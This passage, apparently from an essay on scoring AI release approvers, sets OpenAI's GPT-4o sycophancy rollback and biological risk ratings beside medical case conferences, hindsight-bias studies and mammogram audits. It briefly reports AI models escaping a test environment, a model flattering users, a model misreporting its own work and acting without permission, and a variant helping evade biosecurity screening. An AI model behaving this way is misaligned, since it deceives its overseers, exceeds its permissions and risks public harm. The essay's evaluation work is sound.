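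OpenAI's account leaves out most of what someone would need to score the approvers. OpenAI writes that "we" decided to launch but gives no names or roles, so outsiders can't tell whether one executive overruled the testers or a panel outvoted them. It also doesn't report how many testers there were, how many were uneasy, or whether any asked for a delay. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, but not what testers thought of the other updates.

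### Why one failure can't set the weight

OpenAI would need to know how often testers are uneasy about good updates to judge how well their unease predicts bad ones. Suppose 5% of updates turn out badly, and testers are uneasy about all of those before release. If they are also uneasy about 60% of the good updates, their unease raises the probability that an update is bad from 5% to only about 8%. If they are uneasy about just 5% of the good updates, it raises the probability to about 51%.

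The April failure, a single example of unease before a bad update, fits both cases equally well. The difference between 8% and 51% comes entirely from the good updates. The failure also doesn't show that testers reliably notice bad updates, since testers who notice only three in ten would still have had a 30% chance of noticing this one. Likewise, one bad miss would be a poor reason to ignore the A/B tests if they had correctly favoured the earlier updates.

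More recent cases don't fill the gap. Two OpenAI employees e-mailed executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Written warnings are much better evidence than a remembered feeling, because nobody has to reconstruct them. But the public heard about these e-mails after a failure, and it rarely hears about warnings of failures that never happened.

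Warnings that a company heeds are hard to score for a different reason. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said publicly that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). This time the researchers had test results to support their concerns. But nobody will find out how much harm the model would have done in public use, so their warning can't be scored as a correct alarm or a false one. Running the blocked model on stored tasks, or with a few volunteers, would give at least a partial answer.

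### Writing down the dissent

After the rollback, OpenAI changed its approval rules so that it can block a launch over hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact), deception, unreliability or problems with personality. The company committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgment, even when A/B results are good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and list known limitations with each update. In some cases, it plans to let users who want to give direct feedback try updates early.

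The sycophancy tests were overdue regardless of how accurate the testers had been, because sycophancy was a known risk and OpenAI had no test for it. The promise to give testers' judgments more weight is harder to evaluate, because OpenAI doesn't say how much more, and one failure isn't enough to determine the right amount. OpenAI also didn't promise to keep a record of what the testers predicted.

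In a simple version of such a record, everyone involved would write down, before each update, the chance that the company will roll it back within 30 days. Suppose they do this for 20 updates and the company rolls back one.

| Person | Forecasts | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Approver | 2% every time | 0.048 |
| Nervous tester | 15% every time | 0.058 |
| Selective tester | 15% on four updates, including the bad one, and 2% on the rest | 0.040 |

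On the bad update alone, both testers beat the approver by the same margin. The other 19 updates show that only one tester could tell which updates to worry about. A rollback is an imperfect outcome to score because a company can avoid one by leaving a bad model in place. Measuring the model's behaviour later, with a test chosen beforehand, would be harder to manipulate.

OpenAI now publishes some measurements of sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the fast version of its successor, GPT-5, where lower is better. The card gives no score for the version withdrawn in April. OpenAI could run the test on that version to find out whether the test would have caught the failure that prompted it.

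OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 is closer to the comparable case that the GPT-4o review lacks. OpenAI knew at launch that both versions, Instant and Thinking, did slightly worse than their predecessors on a test of emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. In early trials with real users, Thinking had improved, while Instant seemed to have got worse, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports these results and includes a commitment to investigate further. Later measurements would show whether OpenAI was right to launch despite the warning.

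### Reports of a lowered biological rating

Lowering a risk rating usually frees a company to do something, so it deserves more suspicion than raising one, as Anthropic did in its correction. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had flagged GPT-5 as high-risk for biology in summer 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn. Pearl's (2026) *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* also summarizes the Journal's report but doesn't mention a downgrade.

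OpenAI's published documents don't support the claimed downgrade. In August 2025 the company treated the slower "thinking" version of GPT-5 as High risk in biology. On 12 November it wrote that it was "continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk" in that domain, and in February 2026 it gave a coding model the same rating, "like other recent models". However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) calls that model the first Instant version to be treated as High, although the November document had also covered GPT-5.1 Instant. The November wording may have been imprecise. An internal rating could also have changed without the public one, but the downgrade is unconfirmed and shouldn't count for or against anyone's record.

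In April 2025 OpenAI stopped evaluating the risk from its models' persuasiveness, after recent models had reached "medium", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). A researcher outside the company told Fortune (2025) that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and that terms of service could reasonably deal with it. Even if that is right, without later ratings nobody can check whether "medium" was too high or too low.

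Lowering GPT-5's High rating could have been legitimate. OpenAI had called the rating a precaution and said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. BGR reported that SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risks, found GPT-5 about as capable as o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had described as below the High threshold. Either GPT-5's rating was too high or o3's was too low, and comparing the two models can't show which.

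Benchmark results are also inconclusive. GPT-5 scored about 54% on SecureBio's questions about human pathogens, compared with about 31% for experts, but every model scored below the median expert on a test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols. The threshold concerns novices, so the best evidence would come from testing them. Researchers could randomly assign them to do harmless stand-in laboratory tasks with or without a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. If the group with the model did no better, and the trial was large enough to detect a meaningful advantage, OpenAI would have a good reason to lower the rating.

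"High" describes what the model can do, so better safeguards would not be a good reason. They could justify a lower estimate of the remaining risk. With its safeguards on, GPT-5 refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer tests. But Pearl recounts that the Journal reported hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and that experts judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI said most of the questions were about poisons. Anyone lowering the estimate of remaining risk would have to explain why those exchanges didn't change it.

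The Decoder adds that executives reportedly told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. Blocking them does real harm, and preventing that might justify accepting more risk. But it isn't evidence about what a novice can do with the model. An approver who accepts more risk for the sake of researchers can record that decision without changing the rating.

To tell whether a downgrade reflects new evidence or pressure to release, a reviewer could first check when the evidence was gathered. Evidence that staff gathered before anyone proposed the downgrade, and judged by criteria they had already written, is more convincing than a study commissioned the week before a launch. The reviewer could also check whether the company lowered the ratings of other models with similar results. Lowering only the rating of a model whose safeguards annoyed customers would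 suggest commercial pressure. The people who set the original rating should have a chance to object in writing, particularly if they may soon change jobs. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026, though the company says the team remains.

SecureBio's work on a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is an example of testing with a usable set of dates. The group got access on 26 October 2026, reported its first findings on 30 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with one layer of safeguards off, rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a new variant that refused them all. A later reviewer can see which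 version produced each result and what OpenAI knew before it released the model.

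## Hospital conferences on deaths and complications

OpenAI reopened its GPT-4o decision because something had visibly gone wrong. Doctors have likewise reviewed their own bad results for about a century, at morbidity and mortality conferences, which cover complications and deaths. Because many hospitals hold these conferences, researchers have been able to study what doctors say at them. Other researchers have tested how knowing what happened to a patient affects a reviewer's judgment.

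### Codman's "end result" system

Early in the twentieth century, the Boston surgeon Ernest Codman proposed an "end result" system, which was more thorough than a review of failures. A hospital would follow every patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked, and would ask why if it hadn't. Codman ran a small private hospital this way and published what he found, including his own errors.

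*A Study of the "End Result" System* (1918), a review in the journal *The Hospital*, describes a pamphlet that summarised 270 cases from four years and noted which treatments had failed and the probable reasons. The reviewer found the notes "extraordinarily frank" and thought the approach entirely new. Codman had also worked at Massachusetts General Hospital, a larger institution, but it turned down his plan for evaluating its surgeons, and he left its staff in 1914.

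Codman's list included the patients who did well, so a reader could work out how often he failed. The conferences that became standard in surgery and later in other specialties also reviewed failures, but most did not keep a complete list of patients.

### What happens at a conference

Since 1983, the body that accredits US training programmes for residents (doctors training in a specialty) has required each programme to review cases. It doesn't prescribe a format, and practice varies a lot. *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference* (De Vos, Verhagen and Hamming, 2023) reports that some departments meet occasionally to discuss an interesting case, while others go through their results systematically.

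*Improving the quality of surgical morbidity and mortality conference* (Dermody, Thorne and Morrison, 2025) describes the conference at the University of Michigan's department of ear, nose, throat and neck surgery. Doctors there submit every complication, every death within 90 days of an operation, and every unplanned readmission or return to the operating room within 30 days. They also submit near misses, which could have hurt a patient but didn't. The department's leaders then choose cases in which care departed from accepted practice, or from which colleagues could learn to handle a known complication.

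The resident or fellow most closely involved presents the case. That person knows the details best, but de Vos and colleagues point out that a junior doctor also depends on the senior people in the room and may feel ashamed. At Michigan the presenter has ten minutes and a fixed set of slides, which cover what happened, why the leaders chose the case, what may have contributed, the apparent cause, the published research and what the department should change. A moderator then leads five minutes of discussion. The department typically reviews three cases a month.

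Afterwards, staff use a database to track the cases that call for a change to the system. In one case, a patient did not receive the drugs a doctor had ordered to prevent blood clots. The hospital's software was dropping such orders when patients moved from the surgical area to a ward. Residents had known about the fault for years and had worked around it. The hospital fixed the software for all patients within two weeks of the conference.

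Many departments are worse at this last step. De Vos and colleagues cite a description of the usual pattern as "rinse and repeat", in which the team discusses a case, notes the lesson and moves on to the next presentation.

The Michigan slides record an event, a cause and a proposed remedy, but not how likely the surgeon thought the complication was before operating. Nobody could therefore use them to check whether the surgeon's estimates were well calibrated.

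### Whether doctors discuss errors, and whether it helps

For *Discussion of medical errors in morbidity and mortality conferences* (2003), Pierluissi, Fischer and colleagues sent trained observers to conferences at four American teaching hospitals between July 2000 and April 2001. The observers, who were doctors, noted whether each case included an adverse event (harm to a patient), whether an error had caused it, and whether anyone at the conference called the error an error.

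| | Internal medicine | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Cases observed | 100 | 232 |
| Average time per case | 34.1 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Share of time spent on audience discussion | 15.2% | 36.6% |
| Cases with an adverse event | 37% | 72% |
| Cases in which an error caused an adverse event | 18% | 42% |
| Share of such errors that people discussed as errors | 48% | 77% |
| Share of errors that people traced to a particular cause | 38% | 79% |

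Internal medicine physicians spent three times as long on each case as surgeons did, but devoted 43% of the time to invited speakers. A typical attendee would hear errors discussed seven times a year in internal medicine and 44 times in surgery, according to UCSF's *Study reviews discussion of medical errors at hospital conferences* (2003), a news release from one of the universities involved.

The researchers suspected that the difference came largely from the accrediting body's requirement that surgeons discuss all deaths and complications every week. Internal medicine had no similar requirement. This explanation is plausible, though surgical errors may also be easier to see. Robert Wachter, who ran the medical service at one of the hospitals, objected that the observations were three years old and that many of the changes the researchers wanted had since happened.

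It is much less clear whether the conferences make patients safer. De Vos and colleagues found no definitive evidence that they do, mainly because a hospital's complication rate depends on many other things. Steel, Janda and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review of Morbidity and Mortality meeting standardisation*, found 16 relevant studies, of which 13 used surveys of organisers or participants. They concluded that the evidence is insufficient to guide best practice, but they excluded studies of clinical outcomes, so this conclusion covers only how to run a conference. They mention controlled studies in which deaths and complications fell, but consider those studies' methods too weak to support firm recommendations.

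*Perioperative Team-Based Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Samost-Williams, Rosen and colleagues, 2023) found seven studies, none with a control group, of conferences that bring together surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and others. The most encouraging result came from a community hospital that started monthly conferences on heart surgery and rose from one star to three in a professional society's ratings. However, the conferences were part of a larger improvement project, so the hospital might have improved as much without them.

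*Assessment of the contribution of morbidity and mortality conferences*, a 2012 survey at three French teaching hospitals, found that 91% of 698 participants were satisfied with how their conference ran. This is a good sign for attendance but weak evidence about whether the conferences improve safety.

Recent work on structured formats has a similar limitation. At Michigan, Dermody and colleagues asked attendees to rate presentations for three months before and three months after a change to new slides. The average rating rose from 4.50 to 4.72 out of 5 for overall quality and from 3.61 to 3.80 for corrective actions. The number of responses fell from 127 to 61, so some of the change could reflect who responded. Clearer presentations also don't necessarily mean better care.

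An older study in the review by Samost-Williams and colleagues covered a surgical department that adopted a structured format for its conferences. Most participants judged the complication avoidable in 23% of cases before the change and 54% after it. Care had presumably not worsened that much. The new format made people look at the whole course of treatment, and they traced more complications to decisions before the operation (26% of cases, up from 7%). Perhaps the old format had hidden real errors, or the new one encouraged people to find fault. Either way, the share of complications a department reports as avoidable would depend partly on the format it uses to review them.

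### How knowing the outcome changes the verdict

Everyone at a conference knows how the case ended. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff studied the effect of this knowledge in a 1975 paper, reprinted in a medical journal as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In *Hindsight bias*, he recalls that Paul Meehl's essay "Why I do not attend case conferences" inspired the work.

Fischhoff gave students short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group wasn't told the result. Four other groups were each told that a different outcome had occurred, so three of them were misinformed. Every student then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the description. Students who weren't told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those told that the British had won gave it 57%.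 In all 24 such comparisons, students who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than uninformed students did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Some of that might be reasonable, since a result can teach people something about how such events work. Fischhoff therefore asked another group to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than people who didn't know. Students who had to guess uninformed people's answers made nearly the same mistake.

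Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the description said the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students told of a British victory rated its relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for students who knew no outcome. In a conference, a remark in a patient's notes could easily seem more important for the same reason.

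People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various events. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. An approver who is asked after an incident how much risk they had expected might sincerely make the same mistake.

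FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 work, with 890 participants in 2021, and two failed attempts, from 2024 and 2025. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than the original paper suggests.

Hindsight bias concerns how probable an outcome seemed. Reviewers who know exactly what the odds were can still show outcome bias, which is judging a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor recommends heart surgery to a 55-year-old man. The surgery would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Students gave the decision an average of 0.85 if the man lived and −0.05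 if he died. Seven of the eight students asked about it afterwards said that outcomes shouldn't count, but the ratings from those seven showed the bias.

The students might have suspected that the doctor knew something they didn't, so Baron and Hershey also used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his decision to gamble was rated 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

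The finding came from only twenty students, but it has since been replicated. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people online. Each participant saw only one version, as a real reviewer would, so they couldn't make their answers consistent by remembering an earlier one. The effect was larger than in the original, at roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. Even among people who said that outcomes shouldn't matter, it was 0.64 standard deviations.

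Knowing the outcome can also affect how experts judge care. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 real cases in which a patient had been injured under anaesthesia. For each case they wrote a second version, identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one temporary. They divided the versions between two sets and had 112 practising anaesthetists judge the care, without telling them the purpose of the study. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one.

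This experiment is the most relevant of the three to scoring approvers, because the reviewers were judging their own profession's work. Two approvers who did equally careful work could score 30 points apart because one was unlucky. However, Caplan and colleagues asked for a personal judgment of reasonable practice, and written criteria might have reduced the effect. Every patient in the study had also suffered some injury, so the results don't show how the same reviewers would have judged care that ended well.

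The bias affects research on conferences too. Pierluissi's observers decided whether an error had occurred after hearing the whole case, including how the patient fared. Some of the errors they counted may have looked like errors only because the patient did badly.

Baron and Hershey accept that a bad outcome can be reasonable evidence about a decision when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A reviewer would therefore have some justification for considering the outcome when the approval file has little information, but much less when the file is complete. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, recommends that an independent panel judge the process of care without learning the outcome. This is easier when reviewing a stored scan than at a meeting called because a patient died.

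### Lessons without an error rate

Bernstein (2016), an orthopaedic surgeon, points out that if a surgeon forgets to prescribe drugs to prevent blood clots, the mistake won't come up at the conference until a patient gets a clot. By then the surgeon may have made the same mistake many times. Conferences also miss errors whose consequences take a long time to appear.

In a hypothetical hospital, staff forget to give the drug in 100 of 1,000 operations. Clots form in 4% of the patients who didn't get the drug and in 1% of those who did.

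| | Operations | Clots | Operations without a clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug forgotten | 100 | 4 | 96 |
| Drug given | 900 | 9 | 891 |
| Total | 1,000 | 13 | 987 |

The conference reviews the 13 clots and finds that the drug was forgotten in four of them, or 31%, although the error rate across all 1,000 patients is 10%. Forgetting the drug quadruples the risk of a clot, but nobody can calculate that without data on the 987 patients who did well. Someone who saw only the 13 patients with clots might conclude that the drug hardly matters, since nine of them had received it.

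The conference can still be worth holding. One of the four cases might reveal that the software deletes orders, and the hospital can fix the software without knowing how often it happened. A single case is often enough to find a fault, even though it can't establish how common the fault is. Pierluissi's observers found a harmful error in 42% of surgical cases, but that is a share of the cases surgeons brought to the conference, so it doesn't measure how often operations go wrong.

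Conferences miss some bad outcomes. American hospitals also track harm with standard indicators, and in *Surgical M&M* the surgeon Karen Deveney discusses a 2018 study that found little overlap between the cases surgeons reported to their conferences and the cases those indicators identified. *Code S* (Au, Kim and colleagues, 2020) also lists under-reporting as a common flaw of the conferences. Michigan accepts reports of near misses, which helps a little, but only if somebody notices one and submits it. Anthropic's missing filters would have been a poor candidate for such a meeting in February 2026, because nobody had been hurt and the people writing the report hadn't noticed that the filters were missing.

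De Vos and colleagues describe a format that avoids much of this problem. Every week, the surgical teams at Leiden University Medical Center discuss all the patients discharged in the past week, whether or not anything went wrong, and everyone scheduled for the following week. They therefore discuss each patient both before and after treatment. De Vos and colleagues think this gives staff a better sense of how often things go well, but they report no measurements of it.

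This is scheduled re-review, close to what Codman wanted. A team that worked this way could count complications per patient treated. If, at the earlier meeting, its surgeons also wrote down each patient's chance of a complication, the team could score those forecasts at the later one. That would take a few seconds per patient, though a busy team might reasonably question how it would use the scores.

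### Blame and legal protection

United States law generally protects what doctors say in these conferences from use in malpractice claims, but not the patient's medical records, so an injured patient can still sue over the treatment.

The argument for protection is that doctors will say less if they expect their words to be used in court, and the hospital will then learn less. Many departments also try to avoid blaming individuals. One of Michigan's principles is that "it is the process, not the individual, who failed". The residents there who had spent years working around the faulty software would have had little reason to say so at a meeting meant to find a culprit.

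Legal protection alone doesn't make people candid. The conferences that Pierluissi and colleagues observed had it, yet the senior doctors leading them rarely acknowledged having made an error themselves. De Vos and colleagues report that a strong team spirit helps people support each other but can also make them hold back criticism of a colleague. Anonymity may not help much. In one study that Steel and colleagues reviewed, participants liked anonymous conferences, but anonymity didn't change how much they thought they learned or whether they discussed systems or individuals.

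The main objection is that these practices can shield poor performers. Russell (2021), who chaired a university surgery department, writes in *Improving surgery* that the conference now puts less emphasis on individual performance and treats the surgeon as a "crew member" rather than the "captain". Russell accepts that the change has rightly exposed flaws in hospital systems. But a surgeon with twice as many complications as any colleague could present one case after another, each plausibly explained by a problem with the schedule or the software. If the rule is that individuals don't fail, nobody at the meeting is supposed to conclude that the surgeon is the problem, and patients never hear the discussion. Confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to find out how often this happens.

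Some evidence suggests that surgeons are less forgiving than the objection implies. De Vos and colleagues describe a children's surgery department that had attributed nearly all errors to individuals. After it adopted a structured format meant to bring out system problems, it still attributed 79% of failures to individuals. De Vos and colleagues consider that too high because safety research usually finds more system errors than individual ones. However, naming a person's mistake in a closed meeting is different from stopping that person from operating.

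Under a common compromise called "just culture", staff aren't punished for honest mistakes but remain answerable for reckless behaviour. Safer Care Victoria (2024), an Australian state agency, bases its framework for the conferences on this idea. Michigan also has a separate committee for evaluating professional practice, which reviews submitted cases when appropriate. Keeping that evaluation separate from the conferences seems sensible, and AI companies that want staff to report their own mistakes would face the same choice.

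The conflict is smaller than it looks, because discussing selected failures is a poor way to identify bad surgeons. A hospital can identify them better by counting each surgeon's complications across all their operations and adjusting for how sick the patients were. It can get those counts from ordinary medical records, without using anything a doctor said at the conference.

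## Radiology's re-reading of scans once called normal

Breast screening audits are medicine's closest match to a check on low-risk classifications. Hospital case conferences start with patients who had bad outcomes, while breast screening services also count everyone whose scans they call normal.

In England, the National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every three years. If a woman gets a normal result but a doctor diagnoses breast cancer before her next screening, the cancer is called an interval cancer, and the screening service re-reads her old mammogram. An interval cancer doesn't by itself show that anyone made a mistake, because it may have started growing after the scan or may not have been visible on an X-ray.

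### How the English programme classes an old scan

Under *Breast screening*, the programme's 2024 guidance, at least two reviewers read the old mammogram independently, before they see the images from the diagnosis. They write down any abnormal sign and how suspicious it looks, then look at the later images to check that the sign was in the same place as the cancer. They put the case in one of four classes.

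| Class | What the reviewers conclude |
|---|---|
| Satisfactory | The old scan looks normal or benign, and there was no reason to call the woman back |
| Satisfactory with learning points | There were signs, but they were hard to see, and not every reader would have called her back |
| Unsatisfactory | The cancer is obvious, and every reviewer would have called her back |
| Unclassifiable | The later images are missing, or a clinic had already examined that breast after the scan and cleared her |

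If the reviewers disagree, or think the cancer is obvious only with hindsight, the case goes in the second class. An "unsatisfactory" case counts as a safety incident, and the service has a legal duty to be open with the patient about it. Under *Interval cancers and applying duty of candour* (2025), the service writes to ask the patient whether she wants to know the result, and the people who read her original scan don't lead the meeting.

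For every 1,000 women screened, the programme finds about nine cancers at the appointment, and about three more, called interval cancers, appear before the next appointment. About 80% of the interval cancers were not visible on the earlier scan. Most readers would have missed another 13% because they were so subtle, but would have caught the remaining 7%.

About 991 of the 1,000 women are therefore cleared. Counting all their later cancers as errors gives a low-risk error rate of 0.3%. Counting only the visible ones gives 0.06%, and counting only those most readers would have caught gives 0.02%. *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2020) puts interval cancers in England at about 6,000 a year, so the three definitions give roughly 6,000, 1,200 and 420 errors a year.

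The programme fixed its counting rules in advance. The official rate is the number of invasive cancers diagnosed within 36 months of a screen, divided by the number of eligible women screened. Reviewers also look at non-invasive cancers and at cancers diagnosed up to 40 months after a screen, because cases excluded from the rate can still be instructive.

*Interval cancers in the NHS breast cancer screening programme* (Bennett, Sellars and Moss, 2011) describes a regular exchange of data between regional screening centres and cancer registries, which brings cases to light without anyone having to complain. Among women screened between 1997 and 2003, the rate of interval cancers per 1,000 was 0.55 in the first year after a normal scan, 1.13 in the second and 1.22 in the third. An audit that stopped after twelve months would have found less than a fifth of these cancers.

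A single service's error rate is calculated from a small number of errors. Cox and Powell (2014), in *Audit and root-cause analysis of classification 2 and 3 interval cancers*, report that their service screened 93,296 women over three years and had 220 interval cancers. Reviewers put 52 of these cancers in the second or third class, which is 0.06% of the women screened. A national survey found that screening units classified cases differently, which makes such rates hard to compare between services.

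The audit also misses some errors. If one reader overlooks a cancer and another catches it at the next routine screening, it isn't an interval cancer and isn't counted in the rate.

Sometimes a reader notices something on a scan, and a clinic investigates and clears the woman. If cancer later appears in the same spot, reviewers check whether the clinic examined the right place, used the right tests and followed the guidance. The clinician who cleared her can't be a reviewer but must be told the result. The guidance warns that hindsight can bias these reviews, and says that most of the assessments were adequate. OpenAI's release of the flattering GPT-4o was more like these cases than like a missed spot on a scan, because testers had raised a concern and the approvers decided to go ahead.

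### Re-reading with and without knowing the outcome

English reviewers start without knowing where the cancer is, but they know that there is one. Several research groups have measured how much such knowledge changes reviewers' verdicts. They used real scans and experienced radiologists, whereas the laboratory experiments on hindsight mostly used students.

In the largest of these comparisons, the Norwegian study *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005), six radiologists re-read the earlier scans of 231 women with interval cancers. In the blinded reading, these scans were mixed with 490 others, most of them normal. The radiologists classed 20% of the interval cancers as missed when working alone and 23% when working in pairs. When they knew about the cancers, they classed 36% as missed when working alone and 34% by consensus.

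*The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) describes an experiment by Ciatto and colleagues in which six radiologists read the same 100 scans three times, two weeks apart. Twenty of the scans came from women who later had interval cancers. On average, the radiologists classed 24% of these cancers as missed in the first reading, when they knew nothing about them; 33% in the second, after learning that the set included interval cancers; and 42% in the third, when they saw the images from the diagnosis. They may have remembered some scans by the third reading, so practice could explain part of the rise.

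In Stockholm, radiologists re-read 59 old scans, once mixed with eight times as many others and once without them. *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm* (McCann, 1999) reports that the share of the 59 they classed as missed cancers almost doubled without the other scans.

The most realistic test was also one of the smallest. Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006), in *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, changed the labels on 21 old scans and mixed them into radiologists' daily work, never more than one a day. The radiologists caught three of the cancers. They had caught six in the centre's usual review, where the old scans were also mixed with normal ones but the readers knew it was a review.

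| Study | Interval cancers | Classed as missed by readers who knew less | Classed as missed by readers who knew more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 231 | 20–23% | 34–36% |
| Ciatto and colleagues | 20 | 24% | 42% |
| Stockholm | 59 | 12–15% | 25–27% |
| Gordon and colleagues | 21 | 14% | 29% |

The apparent error rate was about one and a half to two times as high when reviewers knew more as when they were blinded. Gordon and colleagues' result depends on only three scans, and they suggested that it could help radiologists defend themselves in court, but the larger studies found a difference in the same direction.

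Only part of this difference is bias. A radiologist who knows where the cancer was can say whether it was visible at all, which is useful for training. One who doesn't know can show whether a colleague would probably have caught it in ordinary work, which is a fairer way to judge the original reader. The Norwegian researchers recommend using both designs. For *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, a review of a screening trial, five radiologists read 110 earlier scans blinded. They then discussed the 57 on which at least one of them had seen something, with full knowledge of the cancers. They counted the other 53 as true negatives without looking again.

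The definition of a miss affected the miss rate even more than the blinding did. In the Norwegian study, only three of the 231 cancers (1.3%) counted as missed when the old scan had to look at least "probably malignant". The highest miss rate from the same scans was 35.9%.

Informed reviewers may also agree with each other merely because they all know the outcome. The share of cancers that individual radiologists called missed ranged from 10% to 40% in Ciatto's first reading and from 35% to 50% in the last. Similarly, a panel that knows about an incident might agree almost unanimously that an approval was careless, even though its members would have disagreed about the same file before they knew.

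The normal scans in a mixed set also show how often a reviewer raises false alarms. In Stockholm, the three reviewers would have called back 3%, 8% and 11% of women with normal scans. Two of them also marked the wrong place on the cancer cases almost as often as the right one.

### RADPEER and its scores

Most of radiology has no equivalent of the interval-cancer audit, because following every patient to a final diagnosis would take too long and cost too much. Departments compare radiologists with each other instead. The most widely used system in North America is RADPEER, run by the American College of Radiology. A radiologist reading a new scan usually looks at the patient's previous one anyway, and with RADPEER also scores the colleague's report on that earlier scan.

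In the American College of Radiology's *Radpeer Data Dictionary*, a score of 1 means that the reviewer agrees with a colleague's report. A 2 means that the colleague understandably missed something, and a 3 means that the colleague got something wrong that a radiologist should get right most of the time. The reviewer adds "a" to a 2 or 3 if the difference is unlikely to matter to the patient and "b" if it is likely to. Older versions also had a 4, for getting something wrong that a radiologist should almost always get right.

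O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski (2013), in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, collected rates from six earlier studies. Reviewers in those studies disagreed with between 2.9% and 4.4% of reports, and gave a 3 or a 4 to between 0.2% and 3.0%. In their own trial at a Canadian practice, reviewers disagreed with only 0.7% of 1,705 reports, and with none of the 385 mammogram reports. The mammogram result is weak evidence of accuracy, because if visible cancers were as rare in those scans as in English screening, the expected number of missed cancers was only about 0.2.

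RADPEER scores seem to understate errors. In one earlier study, some reviewers gave a 1, for agreement, and then criticised the report in their comments. At one institution, some radiologists never gave a 2 and others gave it to 7.3% of reports. Reviewers are also supposed to score every earlier scan they consult, but they skip some when busy, and O’Keeffe and colleagues think these are probably the most complex ones. In the Canadian trial, software chose the cases at random, which should have prevented this selective skipping. Reviewers still left 24% unscored, partly because of missing images, and one radiologist scored only 75 of 288.

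The American Medical Foundation's *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review* (2013) reports that external reviewers found significant errors in 3% to 4% of scans, up to ten times the rate from internal RADPEER reviews. The foundation carries out external reviews, so it has an interest in this result. In blinded research studies, radiologists have disagreed on 30% or more of scans, but research sets contain a higher proportion of abnormal scans than ordinary work does, so there is more to disagree about.

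The scores also depend heavily on who gives them. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012), 21 specialists scored the same 25 cases without seeing the original radiologists' names. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose only to 0.20 when the researchers reduced the scale to two levels, based on whether a case needed further review. In 20 of the 25 cases, the specialists didn't agree on whether there was a discrepancy. Somebody had already flagged all of these cases as discrepant, so they were probably harder to agree on than ordinary scans, but they are the kind of case that would decide a radiologist's record.

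### From scoring to peer learning

Many departments have replaced scoring with "peer learning", in which radiologists submit instructive cases, discuss them as a group and look for ways to prevent similar mistakes. The departments keep these discussions separate from any staff evaluation.

In RSNA's *Peer Learning vs. Peer Review* (2018), a report from a radiology conference, the radiologist Jennifer Broder explained the appeal of moving from scored peer review to peer learning. Radiologists worry that scores will affect their colleagues' evaluations and their own working relationships, so they "go through the motions of scoring" and may skip cases with significant errors. *Transitioning From Peer Review to Peer Learning* (Larson, Broder and colleagues, 2020) adds that in nearly 20 years nobody had shown that scoring measures performance validly or has a meaningful effect on it.

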